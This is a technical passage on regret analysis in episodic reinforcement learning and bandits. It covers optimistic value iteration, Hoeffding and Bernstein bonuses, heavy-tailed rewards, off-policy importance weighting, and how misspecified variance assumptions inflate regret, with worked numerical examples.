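The model in most regret proofs is episodic. There are S states and A actions, and the learner plays K episodes of H steps each. (In earlier sections, K was the number of arms.) At step h the learner sees its state s, chooses an action a, and receives a reward with mean r_h(s, a). The next state is then s′ with probability P_h(s′ | s, a). A policy π is a rule that gives an action for each state and step, and its value V^π_h(s) is the expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode. The best possible values V* satisfy the Bellman equation,

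Q*_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + Σ_s′ P_h(s′ | s, a) V*_{h+1}(s′), with V*_h(s) = max_a Q*_h(s, a).

Since V*_{H+1} = 0, a learner who knew the mean rewards and transitions could compute every value by working backward from the last step. Regret is the sum over episodes of V*_1 − V^π_1 at the starting state, where π is the policy the learner used in that episode.

### Two averages, and why boundedness is enough

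The Bellman equation contains two unknown expectations, the mean reward and the expected value of the next state, written PV. The learner estimates the mean reward as in a bandit. To estimate PV, it replaces the transition probabilities P with the observed frequencies P̂. Suppose a robot has pushed a door ten times, and the door opened seven times. If an open door is worth 10 from then on and a closed one 4, the estimate P̂V is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. This is the sample mean of the ten next-state values, so the earlier bounds on sample means apply to it, with next-state values in place of rewards.

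Papers on this model rarely state a tail assumption, because they assume every reward lies between 0 and 1. Values then lie between 0 and H, and Hoeffding's lemma gives next-state values a variance proxy of H²/4. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, assume the learner knows the rewards, and remark that unknown random rewards pose no real difficulty. The averaged rewards have a range of 1, while the averaged next-state values have a range of H, so the transitions cause most of the uncertainty.

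Values can stay bounded even when reward noise is unbounded, because a value is an expectation and depends on the rewards only through their means. If the mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, the values lie between 0 and H, and only the reward average needs a tail assumption. Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, assume rewards between 0 and 1 and note that the extension to sub-Gaussian rewards is straightforward.

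### Optimistic value iteration

Azar and colleagues' algorithm, UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), applies the idea of UCB to the Bellman equation. Before each episode, the learner starts from V_{H+1} = 0 and works backward, computing

Q_h(s, a) = min{r_h(s, a) + (P̂V_{h+1})(s, a) + b_h(s, a), H} and V_h(s) = max_a Q_h(s, a).

It then plays the action with the largest Q_h at every step. The bonus b_h(s, a) plays the part of the confidence radius. With N visits to action a in state s at step h, the Hoeffding bonus is of order

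H√(log(1/δ)/N).

On a good event, the estimated values are never below the best possible ones. The proof is by induction, backward from the last step:

1. At step H + 1, both V and V* are zero.
2. Suppose V_{h+1} ≥ V*_{h+1} in every state. Then P̂V_{h+1} ≥ P̂V*_{h+1}, because P̂ is an average with non-negative weights.
3. If the bonus is at least the error of P̂V*_{h+1}, then P̂V*_{h+1} + b_h ≥ PV*_{h+1}. *This line uses the tail bound.*
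4. Adding the reward gives Q_h ≥ Q*_h. If the cap at H applies instead, Q_h = H, which no true value exceeds.
5. Taking the maximum over actions gives V_h ≥ V*_h.

Line 3 needs a concentration bound only for V*, which is fixed although unknown to the learner. A union bound over states, actions, steps and visit counts covers every combination that can occur, so each interval gets an error probability of δ/(SAHK).

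With 5 states, 2 actions, 20 steps per episode, a million episodes and a total error probability of 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a one-sided radius of 2.1 after 1,000 visits, on a scale from 0 to 20. The published bonuses are much larger, partly because they contain the logarithm instead of its square root. The original UCBVI bonus, 7H log(5SAKH/δ)/√N, is above 20 for the first 27,600 visits, so the cap at H applies and the estimate is uninformative. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) reduces the factor 7 to 2, with a slightly larger logarithm, and its bonus falls below 20 after about 2,900 visits.

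### Adding up the bonuses

Since V_1 ≥ V*_1, the regret of an episode is at most V_1 − V^π_1 at the starting state, where π is the learner's own policy. Both quantities follow a backward recursion with the same actions, so at any state the learner visits,

V_h − V^π_h ≤ b_h + (P̂ − P)V_{h+1} + P(V_{h+1} − V^π_{h+1}).

The last term is the expected difference one step later. Applying the inequality repeatedly until the episode ends bounds the episode's regret by the expected sum of its bonuses and estimation errors (P̂ − P)V_{h+1}. If each error were at most the corresponding bonus, the total regret would be at most about twice the sum of all the bonuses.

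The n visits to one combination of state, action and step contribute 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is at most 2√n. There are SAH combinations and KH visits in total. The sum is largest when the visits are spread evenly, so it is at most 2√(SAH · KH) = 2H√(SAK). Multiplying by H, from the Hoeffding bonus, gives regret of order

H²√(SAK) = √(SAH⁴K),

up to logarithms. Azar and colleagues assume that the transitions are the same at every step, which lets the learner pool visits across steps and saves a factor of √H.

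### The Bernstein bonus and total variance

Hoeffding's bonus allows for next-state values anywhere between 0 and H, but the actual values may be much closer together. If the door opens 70 percent of the time, the next-state value has variance 0.21 × 36 = 7.56, while Hoeffding's proxy is 100. The Bernstein bonus uses the variance:

b_h = c₁√(Var_P̂(V_{h+1}) log(1/δ)/N) + c₂H log(1/δ)/N.

Here Var_P̂(V_{h+1}) is the variance of the estimated values over the observed next states. This is an empirical Bernstein radius, with larger constants. In the example, Bernstein's inequality with the true variance gives a radius of 0.87 after 1,000 visits, while Hoeffding's gives 2.1. After 100,000 visits, the radii are 0.061 and 0.21.

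The variance also improves the regret bound in the worst case, where a single next-state value can have variance H²/4. Adding this up over H steps would give H³/4, but the variances cannot all be large in the same episode. To see why, suppose the rewards are deterministic given the state and action, and let G be the total reward of an episode under policy π. Define

D_h = r_h(s_h, a_h) + V^π_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) − V^π_h(s_h).

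This is the change in the expected total when the learner finds out its next state. By the Bellman equation for π, D_h has mean zero given the past, and its conditional variance is that of the next-state value. The D_h add up to G − V^π_1(s_1), because all the intermediate values cancel. They are martingale differences, so the expected products of different D_h are zero, and

E Σ_h Var_P(V^π_{h+1}) = E(G − V^π_1(s_1))² ≤ H².

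This is the law of total variance. If a coin flip at the start decides whether every later reward is 0 or 1, the next-state variance is about H²/4 at that step and zero afterwards. If a fresh coin flip decides each reward, the variances add up to only about H/4.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the sum of the main bonus terms, up to logarithms, by

√(Σ 1/N) · √(Σ Var) ≤ √(SAH) · √(KH²) = √(SAH³K).

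The bound on the first factor holds because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n grows only like log n for each of the SAH combinations of state, action and step. Compared with the Hoeffding bonus, this saves a factor of √H, or about 4.5 for 20 steps.

The variance makes the induction harder, because raising V_{h+1} can now lower the bonus. Suppose the learner estimates the value of the closed door as 10 instead of 4. The average rises from 8.2 to 10, but the variance falls from 7.56 to zero. With c₁ = 4 and the error probability used above, the variance term falls by more than the average rises when N is below about 825. Chen and colleagues prove that the 1/N term makes up for this if c₂ ≥ c₁² and c₁ ≥ 4. Azar and colleagues instead add a third term to the bonus to account for the difference between the variance of the estimated values and that of V*.

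Drago and colleagues keep that third term but reduce the constants, including a factor of √2 in the main term. They tested the result on RiverSwim, where a swimmer must move against a current to reach a large reward. With 5 states and 10 steps, the smaller bonus lowered regret by a factor of 1.87. Their proven bound is still very loose, and in the example with 5 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, it is vacuous until about 2.4 billion episodes.

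### Values estimated from the same data

The sum of bonuses bounds the regret only if the errors (P̂ − P)V_{h+1} are also small. A bound for a fixed function does not apply to these errors, because V_{h+1} is the learner's own estimate and depends on the same data as P̂. Past transitions at step h determine both P̂ and which states the learner went on to explore, which affects V_{h+1}. For example, if the door happened to open unusually often, the learner has more data about the room behind it and a smaller bonus there. The induction avoided this problem by using the fixed function V*.

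One way to handle this is to bound the error for every possible function. The earlier algorithm UCRL2 did so by measuring the total error of all S transition probabilities, which adds a factor of √S to the main regret term. Azar and colleagues instead split the error into two parts:

(P̂ − P)V_{h+1} = (P̂ − P)V*_{h+1} + (P̂ − P)(V_{h+1} − V*_{h+1}).

The first part involves a fixed function, so Bernstein's inequality applies without any dependence on S. The second part does depend on the data, and the proof bounds it by adding up the errors of the individual transition probabilities. This brings back the factor √S, but multiplied by the spread of V_{h+1} − V*_{h+1}, which shrinks as the estimates improve. In Chen and colleagues' version of the proof, the resulting bound is

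√(SAH³K) + S²AH³,

up to logarithms. The second term does not grow with K, but it dominates until K reaches about S³AH³, which is 2 million episodes in the example.

The MVP (monotonic value propagation) algorithm removes this term. It updates its estimate of a transition distribution only when the visit count reaches a power of two, using only the latest batch of visits. Chen and colleagues analyse it as if all possible next states were drawn in advance, like the rows of rewards in the bandit proof. If the update schedule were fixed, the transitions observed at step h would be independent of the values computed from later steps, and ordinary concentration bounds would apply. Because the schedule is random, the proof takes a union bound over all possible schedules.

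If the learner updated after every episode, the number of schedules would grow exponentially with K. With doubling, there are at most

(4SAHK)^(SAH log₂ K + 1).

The logarithm of this number is still large, of order SAH up to logarithmic factors, and would make a single confidence interval too wide to be useful. The proof applies the union bound only once, to the sum of the errors over all episodes. By the law of total variance, that sum has a standard deviation of order H√K, so after the union bound it is at most of order √(SAH) · H√K = √(SAH³K). This is no larger than the sum of the bonuses.

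### The best known rates

The table gives the regret when transitions can differ from step to step, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Regret | Optimal order once K reaches |
|---|---|---|
| UCBVI, Hoeffding bonus | √(SAH⁴K), after an initial period | Not shown |
| UCBVI, Bernstein bonus | √(SAH³K) + S²AH³ | S³AH³ |
| MVP | The smaller of √(SAH³K) and HK | 1 |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | The smaller of √(SAH³K) and HK | |

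HK is the largest possible regret, and √(SAH³K) falls below it once K exceeds SAH, which is 200 episodes in the example.

Chen and colleagues prove the lower bound with copies of a two-state process. One state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other gives no reward and has no exit. Each action in the rewarding state leads to the other state with probability close to 1/H, and at each step one action has a probability lower by a small margin g. Identifying this safer action at one step takes about A/(Hg²) episodes, because an event of probability 1/H has variance of about 1/H. Until then, the learner keeps making mistakes, each of which reduces the expected reward by about gH, for a total of about gH² per episode. Choosing g = √(A/(HK)) makes the total regret of order √(AH³K), and using S/2 separate copies adds a factor of √S. The next-state variances are of order H at each step, so they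 add up to order H², the largest order the law of total variance allows.

Regret bounds also show how quickly the learner finds a good policy. If it picks one of its K policies uniformly at random, the expected shortfall from the optimal value is the regret divided by K. About SAH³/ε² episodes are therefore enough for an expected shortfall of ε, up to logarithmic factors. This order is also optimal when the learner has a simulator that it can start in any state, so having to reach states through its own actions does not change the worst-case order.

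According to Chen and colleagues, MVP is the only online algorithm proven to have optimal regret from the first episode. No one has proved this for discounted processes that never end, or for episodic ones with the same transitions at every step. Chen and colleagues also do not know whether UCBVI needs its long initial period or whether a better proof could remove it. In Drago and colleagues' experiments, which used the same transitions at every step, UCBVI with a Bernstein bonus had much lower regret than MVP. On RiverSwim, MVP's regret was still growing linearly with the number of episodes when the test ended.

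### Heavy-tailed rewards

If rewards are unbounded and their means are unknown, the learner can use separate bonuses for the next-state average and the reward average. It keeps the Hoeffding or Bernstein bonus for the next-state average and uses a robust estimator for the reward average. If mean rewards in the example lie between 0 and 1 and the raw second moment of the rewards is at most 1, the one-sided reward radius after 1,000 visits is 0.22 for Catoni's estimator, 0.60 for the truncated mean and 0.84 for median of means. All three are smaller than the transition radius of 0.87 for the door.

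Under finite variance, the reward bonuses add up to regret of order σH√(SAK), compared with H√(HSAK) from the transitions. So replacing bounded rewards with finite-variance ones does not change the order of the regret as long as σ is at most about √H and the learner knows a bound on σ².

If rewards have finite moments only up to order α, with α between 1 and 2, the reward radius shrinks like N^(−(α−1)/α), and the reward bonuses sum to order K^(1/α). The transitions still contribute √K, because values remain bounded. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhuang and Sui (2021) proved K^(1/α) + √K to be the optimal dependence on K for fixed reward distributions.

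Later papers extended these results to linear Markov decision processes, in which both the mean reward and the expected next-state value are linear functions of known features. They replace the two averages with two regressions. Rewards need a robust method such as Huber regression, while weighted least squares is enough for next-state values because they are bounded.

In February 2026, Chen, Liu and colleagues published a result for a setting where the learner incurs losses instead of receiving rewards, and an adversary may choose new loss distributions before every episode. A best-of-both-worlds algorithm has to keep its regret low against such an adversary and achieve logarithmic regret if the distributions are fixed, without advance information about which case applies. The losses satisfy E|ℓ|^α ≤ σ^α for some α in (1, 2], and both α and σ are given to the learner. This condition also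 bounds the values, because it implies that every mean loss is between −σ and σ.

| Transitions | Extra condition on losses | Regret against an adversary | Regret with fixed distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | None | σK^(1/α) | log K |
| Unknown | Truncated non-negativity | σ(K^(1/α) + √K) | (log K)² |

The table leaves out factors that depend on S, A and H, and it leaves out logarithms in the adversarial column. In the last column, the constants also depend on the gaps between actions. For a million episodes, K^(1/α) is 1,000 under finite variance (α = 2) and 10,000 when α = 1.5.

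The algorithm for known transitions chooses how often to visit each state-action pair, rather than adding optimistic bonuses to estimated values. In each episode, it picks the visit probabilities that minimise the total estimated loss so far plus a term that discourages extreme choices. It observes losses only for the pairs it visits, so it divides each observed loss by the probability of the visit. This keeps the estimates unbiased but magnifies large losses at rarely visited pairs. The algorithm therefore skips losses above a threshold and adds a correction for the resulting bias.

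When the transitions are unknown, so are the visit probabilities, and the learner divides by upper bounds on them instead. The truncated non-negativity condition controls the sign of the bias from skipping, much as truncated non-positivity does for rewards in AdaR-UCB.

### Evaluating a policy from logged data

Off-policy evaluation also divides by probabilities. The learner has a log of n episodes from one policy, the behaviour policy β, and wants to estimate the value of another policy π without running it. A hospital might want to evaluate a new treatment rule from past records, for example. The importance-weighted return of an episode is WG, where G is its total reward and

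W = Π_h π(a_h | s_h)/β(a_h | s_h).

An episode gets more weight if π is more likely than β to choose its actions. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio, so the learner does not need to estimate them. The weighted return WG has expectation V^π_1, provided that β sometimes takes every action π might take, and an average of n weighted returns is an ordinary sample mean.

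The difficulty is that the weights can be very large. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, the target policy is deterministic, and an episode has 20 steps. Each step multiplies the weight W by 2 if the logged action matches the target policy's choice, and by 0 otherwise. W is therefore 2²⁰ (about a million) with probability 2⁻²⁰, and zero otherwise. Its mean is 1, its second moment is 2²⁰, and its standard deviation is about 1,024.

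Dividing W by 1,024 gives a variable that is 1,024 with probability about one in a million and otherwise 0. So 20 coin flips can produce almost the same distribution as the earlier example where the sample mean performed poorly, a reward of 1,000 with probability one in a million, which may have looked contrived.

To compare intervals, we rescale the rewards so that G lies between 0 and 1. Weighted returns then lie between 0 and 2²⁰, and their variance is at most 2²⁰. The learner can compute both bounds from the two policies without assuming anything about the environment, which is rare for a variance bound. The table gives one-sided radii at δ = 0.05.

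| Interval | Known constants | Radius after 1,000 episodes | Episodes for a radius of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Range 2²⁰ | 40,600 | 165 trillion |
| Bernstein | Range 2²⁰ and variance 2²⁰ | 2,100 | 649 million |
| Catoni | Variance 2²⁰ | 79.5 | 628 million |

Hoeffding's inequality allows for a weighted return that is near each end of its range half the time, which would have a standard deviation of 2¹⁹ instead of 2¹⁰. Each extra step in the episode quadruples the number of episodes needed for Hoeffding's interval, but only doubles it for Bernstein's and Catoni's. With hundreds of millions of episodes, Bernstein's interval around the ordinary sample mean is almost as narrow as Catoni's, but after 1,000 episodes, the range term makes its radius 26 times as large.

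None of these intervals is informative after 1,000 episodes, because the true value is already known to lie between 0 and 1. With probability 0.999, no logged episode matches the target policy at all 20 steps. An interval based only on the sample variance would then contain only the point 0, even if the target policy earned the maximum reward every time.

In this example, the learner can do better by averaging G over only the matching episodes, which have the same distribution as episodes from the target policy. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 150 matches are enough for a radius of 0.1, and collecting them takes about 157 million episodes. This is a quarter of the number needed for Catoni's interval, because the random number of matches no longer adds to the error. The number of episodes needed still doubles with each additional step.

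Estimating rewards and transitions separately can avoid the exponential growth. Suppose each episode has 20 steps with one state per step, actions do not affect the next state, and each reward is between 0 and 1/20. The value of the target policy is then the sum of 20 mean rewards. About half of the logged episodes contain the target's action at any given step. With 1,000 episodes, the sum of the 20 sample means has a radius of about 0.012.

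The importance weight does not use this structure and requires a match over the whole episode. Chen and colleagues measure the mismatch in logged data by the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the best policy visits a pair to how often the data does. In this example, this ratio for the target policy is 2 instead of 2²⁰. It can still be very large if the logged actions rarely lead to the states that the target policy would visit, and infinite if they never do.

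## When the assumed tail is wrong

The regret bound for UCB requires a variance proxy v that is large enough for every arm. If the learner uses a smaller v, its confidence radius is too small, and a run of low rewards from the best arm can make it stop choosing that arm.

### A rare payout and a proxy of 1

Suppose the best arm gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1 and its variance is 99. The other arm always gives 0.5. A learner runs UCB for T = 10,000 rounds with v = 1, so the radius after n pulls is √(4 log T/n), or 6.07/√n.

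While the best arm has returned only zeros, its index equals its radius, which is 6.07/√n after n pulls. The other arm's index is 0.5 plus its own radius, which falls to 0.06 by the end of the run. The learner therefore pulls the best arm only while 6.07/√n is above about 0.56, which allows about 117 pulls. It makes the first 100 within about 3,300 rounds and the other 17 or so over the remaining 6,700.

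The probability of 117 zeros in a row is 0.99¹¹⁷, or about 0.31. In those runs the learner loses 0.5 in nearly every round, about 4,940 in total, so the expected regret is at least about 1,500. With v = 1 and Δ = 0.5, the theorem's upper bound is 296, but the theorem doesn't apply here because the best arm's smallest valid variance proxy is 1,066.

The learner can abandon the best arm even after a payout. If the arm pays out once in its first 117 pulls and not again by pull 392, its sample mean falls to 0.26 and the learner again switches to another arm. This happens with probability 0.023 and adds about 110 to the expected regret.

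For large T, the learner gives up after about 16 log T zeros. The probability of that many zeros is 0.99^(16 log T), or T^(−0.16), so the expected regret is at least of order T^0.84. The table compares this with the regret of the same algorithm for two larger values of v. The last two columns are approximate and ignore random fluctuations in the best arm's sample mean.

| Rounds | Bound promised with v = 1 | Regret with v = 1, at least | Regret with v = 99 | Regret with v = 1,066 |
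|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 296 | 1,500 | 1,300 | 2,100 |
| 1 million | 444 | 57,600 | 8,300 | 51,500 |
| 100 million | 591 | 2.6 million | 14,100 | 141,000 |

At 10,000 rounds, a valid proxy does not help, because v = 1,066 makes the radius so wide that the learner pulls the worse arm about 40 percent of the time. The wrong proxy leads to much higher regret than the valid one only at longer horizons.

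Setting v to the variance, 99, works well in this example, although 99 is not a valid variance proxy. UCB needs a lower-tail bound for the best arm and an upper-tail bound for the others. The best arm here has the rare payout, and because the probability of that payout is below 1/2, the variance is enough for the lower-tail bound. The other arm's reward never varies, so its upper-tail bound holds trivially. If the worse arm had the rare payout instead, v = 99 would not give a valid upper-tail bound.

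### The distribution of regret

In the example, expected regret is an average over many good runs and a large minority of very bad ones. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, proved that very bad runs also occur when the assumptions are correct, although much less often. They study algorithms that attain the Lai–Robbins lower bound, including its constant, on a one-parameter exponential family, such as Gaussians with a known variance. For Gaussians and many other continuous families, every such algorithm satisfies

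P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for x between T^a and cT, where a is any number between 0 and 1 and c is a suitable constant. The symbol ≈ means that the ratio of the logarithms of the two sides tends to 1.

For two Gaussian arms with variance 1, the regret of standard algorithms in a typical run is usually close to 2 log T/Δ, with a variance of about 8 log T/Δ² across such runs. When Δ = 0.2 and T = 10,000, that means 92 with a standard deviation of 43. But with probability roughly 1/T, the regret is proportional to T. These runs are too rare to change the order of the expected regret, but they dominate the higher moments, so the expected squared regret grows almost as fast as T or faster.

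The proof compares two bandits. In the real one, arm 1 is best, with mean μ₁, and arm 2 has mean μ₂. In the other, arm 1 has a mean z below μ₂, so an optimized algorithm pulls it only about log T/KL(z, μ₂) times, where KL(z, μ) is the divergence between the members of the family with means z and μ. In the real bandit, n rewards from arm 1 look like rewards with mean z with probability about exp(−n KL(z, μ₁)). When they do, the algorithm behaves as it would in the other bandit and pulls arm 2 in almost every round. This happens with probability at least about

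T^(−KL(z, μ₁)/KL(z, μ₂)).

For Gaussians, the ratio of divergences is ((μ₁ − z)/(μ₂ − z))², which approaches 1 as z goes to minus infinity, so the probability of regret proportional to T is at least about 1/T. The expected regret is of order log T, so Markov's inequality gives the matching upper bound.

A lower z corresponds to fewer but worse rewards. In the example with Δ = 0.2, if z is one standard deviation below μ₂, the bad luck must last about 18 pulls and the ratio is 1.44. If z is three standard deviations below, two pulls are enough and the ratio is 1.14. Very large regret is therefore most likely to start with a few very low rewards from the best arm. Overestimating the worse arm for most of the run would require a number of unusually high rewards proportional to T, which is exponentially unlikely.

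The regret tail is lighter when rewards are 0 or 1, because no reward can be below 0. The smallest possible ratio is then log(1 − μ₁)/log(1 − μ₂). It is 1.36 for means of 0.5 and 0.4, and Fan and Glynn's simulations with 5,000 rounds agreed with this. But the ratio approaches 1 as the two means get closer.

### A Gaussian variance that is too small

The same argument shows what happens when the learner assumes a variance of v but the true variance is σ². The assumed variance determines how many bad rewards make the algorithm give up, and the true variance determines how likely they are. For an algorithm optimized for Gaussian rewards with variance v, Fan and Glynn's formula is

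P(regret > x) ≈ x^(−v/σ²).

If the true variance σ² is larger than the assumed variance v, the expected regret grows at least about as fast as T^(1 − v/σ²). This rate is √T when the true variance is twice the assumed one, and T^(3/4) when it is four times as large. In simulations of two arms with means of 0.1 and 0 and true variances from 1 to 4, the tail exponents approached the predicted values.

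Fan and Glynn conclude that even slight misspecification makes regret grow as a power of T. This is true in the limit, but a small error may not matter at practical horizons. If the true standard deviation is 10 percent larger than assumed, regret grows as T^0.17. Ignoring constants, T^0.17 is about 11 after a million rounds, while log T is about 14. The power overtakes the logarithm only at around 10 million rounds.

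Correlated rewards have a similar effect even if the assumed variance is correct. Suppose each reward's deviation from the mean is β times that of the same arm's previous reward, plus fresh Gaussian noise. The variance of a long average is then (1 + β)/(1 − β) times its value for independent rewards. The regret exceeds x with probability at least about x^(−(1 − β)/(1 + β)), so for β = 0.5 the expected regret grows at least about as fast as T^(2/3). The martingale bounds don't cover these rewards, because the conditional mean of the next reward depends on the previous one.

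### Paying for a lighter tail

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to explore more by dividing the divergence in the algorithm's index by 1 + b. For Gaussian rewards, this widens the radius by a factor of √(1 + b). The probability that regret exceeds x then falls at least as fast as x^(−(1 + b)), and expected regret stays logarithmic for all sub-Gaussian rewards with a variance proxy of up to (1 + b)v. However, expected regret rises by a factor of 1 + b to leading order. No algorithm can avoid this increase if its probability of regret proportional to T is at most about T^(−(1 + b)) on every bandit in a class, because the Lai–Robbins lower bound for that class then rises by the same factor.

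The version of UCB with δ = 1/T² already includes such a margin. Its radius, √(4v log T/n), is √2 times the optimized Gaussian radius, so b = 1. With Gaussian rewards, it can tolerate a true variance of up to nearly 2v. This margin is far too small for the example with the rare payout of 100, where Fan and Glynn's general formula with b = 1 gives the same exponent, 0.16, as the direct calculation.

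An algorithm's regret can have a much lighter tail if the algorithm gives up logarithmic expected regret. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, derive the best possible trade-off between expected regret and its tail for sub-Gaussian noise. If the learner accepts expected regret of order √T, both on each fixed bandit and in the worst case, the probability of regret proportional to T can fall like exp(−√T), ignoring logarithmic factors. The extra expected regret is substantial, since for a million rounds √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14. The algorithm does not need to know the proxy, although knowing it improves the constants.

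Giving the algorithm the horizon T in advance can also make large regret less likely. If its regret on a fixed bandit is of order T^β, the probability of regret above x can fall like exp(−T^β) when it is given T, but only like exp(−x^β) when it isn't. The difference is largest for moderate x.

### Bounded and moment-bounded rewards

Fan and Glynn's upper bounds cover one-parameter families, but many applications assume only a range or a moment bound. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, April 2026) extends the upper bounds to rewards with a known range and to rewards with a known bound on a raw moment of order 1 + ε, which includes the finite-variance case. The paper's algorithm builds each arm's index from KL_inf, which it computes from all the rewards observed so far from that arm.

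They prove that the probability of pulling the i-th best arm more than x times falls at least as fast as x^(−(i − 1)), on the same logarithmic scale. This rate is 1/x for the second-best arm and 1/x² for the third, because both arms better than the third have to look bad at once.

When x is at least some fixed power of T, the 1/x bound for the second-best arm already follows from logarithmic expected regret and Markov's inequality. The theorem adds more for lower-ranked arms and for smaller x.

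The upper bound matches the lower bound when the ratio of divergences can come arbitrarily close to 1, as it does for Gaussians. Panda and Agrawal also prove a sharper upper bound for rewards that take finitely many known values, and it matches the lower bound. Neither result covers all bounded or moment-bounded rewards. For example, if the best arm always gives a reward of 1, its early rewards can't be unusually low. The lower bound is then trivial, but the upper bound is still 1/x for the second-best arm. The exact regret tail for these two classes therefore remains open.

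### What data can reveal

In the rare-payout example, the learner cannot detect from the data that v = 1 is wrong in the runs that go wrong. In these runs, 31 percent of the total, it sees 117 zeros from the best arm, which are consistent with v = 1. If the arm pays 100 even once after paying 0, the learner can reject v = 1 immediately, because one of the two rewards must be at least 50 from the mean, and a deviation that large has probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ if v = 1.

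Data can refute a tail assumption or a variance bound but cannot confirm one without further assumptions, because a rare large reward may not have occurred yet, as in the Bahadur–Savage theorem. Hammouda and colleagues prove a related impossibility result using distributions like the one in this example, where a single value has nearly all the probability. Formal tests have the same limitation. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* notes that a test that is valid over a rich class of distributions often has no useful power.

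A learner who knows that rewards are sub-Gaussian may still be unable to estimate the proxy. Liu, Xu and Xing (2026), in *Estimation of the sub-Gaussian Parameter*, prove that no estimator's worst-case error goes to zero as the number of rewards n grows, even if the learner knows an upper limit on the proxy. For rewards between −1 and 1, the worst-case error can shrink, but only at the rate 1/√(log n), so going from a thousand rewards to a million reduces it by a factor of √2.

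The optimal variance proxy is the largest value of the function h(λ) = (2/λ²) log E exp(λ(X − μ)). It is hard to estimate because, at large λ, h depends on rewards too rare to appear in the sample. Liu and colleagues estimate h from the data and take its maximum only over |λ| ≤ (log n)^α, for some α below 1/2. If h peaks at a moderate λ, the error shrinks like 1/√n.

The limit on λ makes the estimate depend on the units of the reward. For a click with probability 0.01, scored 0 or 1, h peaks at λ ≈ 9.2. With α = 1/4, which the paper uses in its simulations, the search stops at 1.6 when n = 1,000. Even if h were known exactly up to that point, the estimate would be 0.018, while the true proxy is 0.107. Scoring a click as 100 instead of 1 moves the peak to 0.092, well inside the search range. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a limit chosen from the data would be more practical.

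The estimator can also help detect rewards that are not sub-Gaussian, because for such rewards it grows without limit as n increases. It grows at least like log n for Laplace rewards, whose tails are exponential, and at least like n^(2/3)/log n for Student's t rewards with 3 degrees of freedom. This check complements the plot of running maxima that Zhang and colleagues proposed.

The Hill estimator is a standard check for power-law tails. It averages the logarithms of the ratios of the k largest rewards to the (k+1)th largest, and the inverse of that average estimates the tail exponent a. The variance is finite only if a is above 2. With 10,000 insurance claims whose tail is exactly 1/x³ and k = 100, the estimate is about 3 with a standard error of 0.3, which is good evidence against infinite variance if the power law continues. But the largest of these claims is typically around $22,000,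 so the data can't show whether the tail continues beyond that or stops at a cap of $1 million.

Extrapolating a fitted tail can also make large values look impossible. Liu and colleagues examined this in a genetics application, where a common method fits a generalized Pareto distribution to roughly the largest tenth of simulated test scores. For one algorithm and dataset, 255 of 279 fits implied a maximum possible score. Eight observed scores were above their fitted maximum, so the method gave them p-values of exactly zero, which they call a clear underestimate.

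Normality tests are a weak check on the sub-Gaussian assumption, because rewards can be sub-Gaussian without being normal. Fair coin flips, for example, are strictly sub-Gaussian but fail a normality test in any large sample. Comparing the sample variance with the assumed variance proxy v is more relevant. A valid proxy is never smaller than the true variance, so a sample variance far above v is a reason to stop trusting the confidence intervals.

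### When the range is the real question

Papers on heavy-tailed bandits often justify assuming heavy tails by naming applications. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* lists financial investment, online advertising and network management, where rare extreme outcomes can dominate performance. These examples don't establish how heavy the tails are in any one system, which can depend on the reward the designer chooses. Revenue from an advert, for example, may vary enormously, while a click is always 0 or 1.

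Many rewards are bounded by design. A star rating lies between 1 and 5, and an insurer can cap the claims it pays. Bounded rewards are always sub-Gaussian, so the practical question is whether the learner knows the range.

An unknown range can increase regret as much as a heavy tail can. The payout of 100 is bounded, but it still leads to regret of order T^0.84 when v is too small. Ashutosh and colleagues proved that knowing only that some limit exists is not enough for logarithmic regret. They also point out that the limits learners use are often estimated from small samples and therefore prone to error.

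Even when the learner knows the range, Hoeffding's proxy may be very large. For rewards between 0 and 100, it is 2,500. In the rare-payout example, the factor v/Δ that multiplies log T in the regret bound is 5,000. For UCB-V, the corresponding factor σ²/Δ + c is only 100, because the worse arm's variance σ² is zero and the range c is 100.

A designer can also create a small range by capping large rewards, but this changes the means. Capping the best arm's reward at 10 lowers its mean from 1 to 0.1, below that of the arm that always gives 0.5. Any cap below 50 reverses the order of the two arms, and an algorithm with low regret on the capped rewards will then settle on the arm with the lower true mean.
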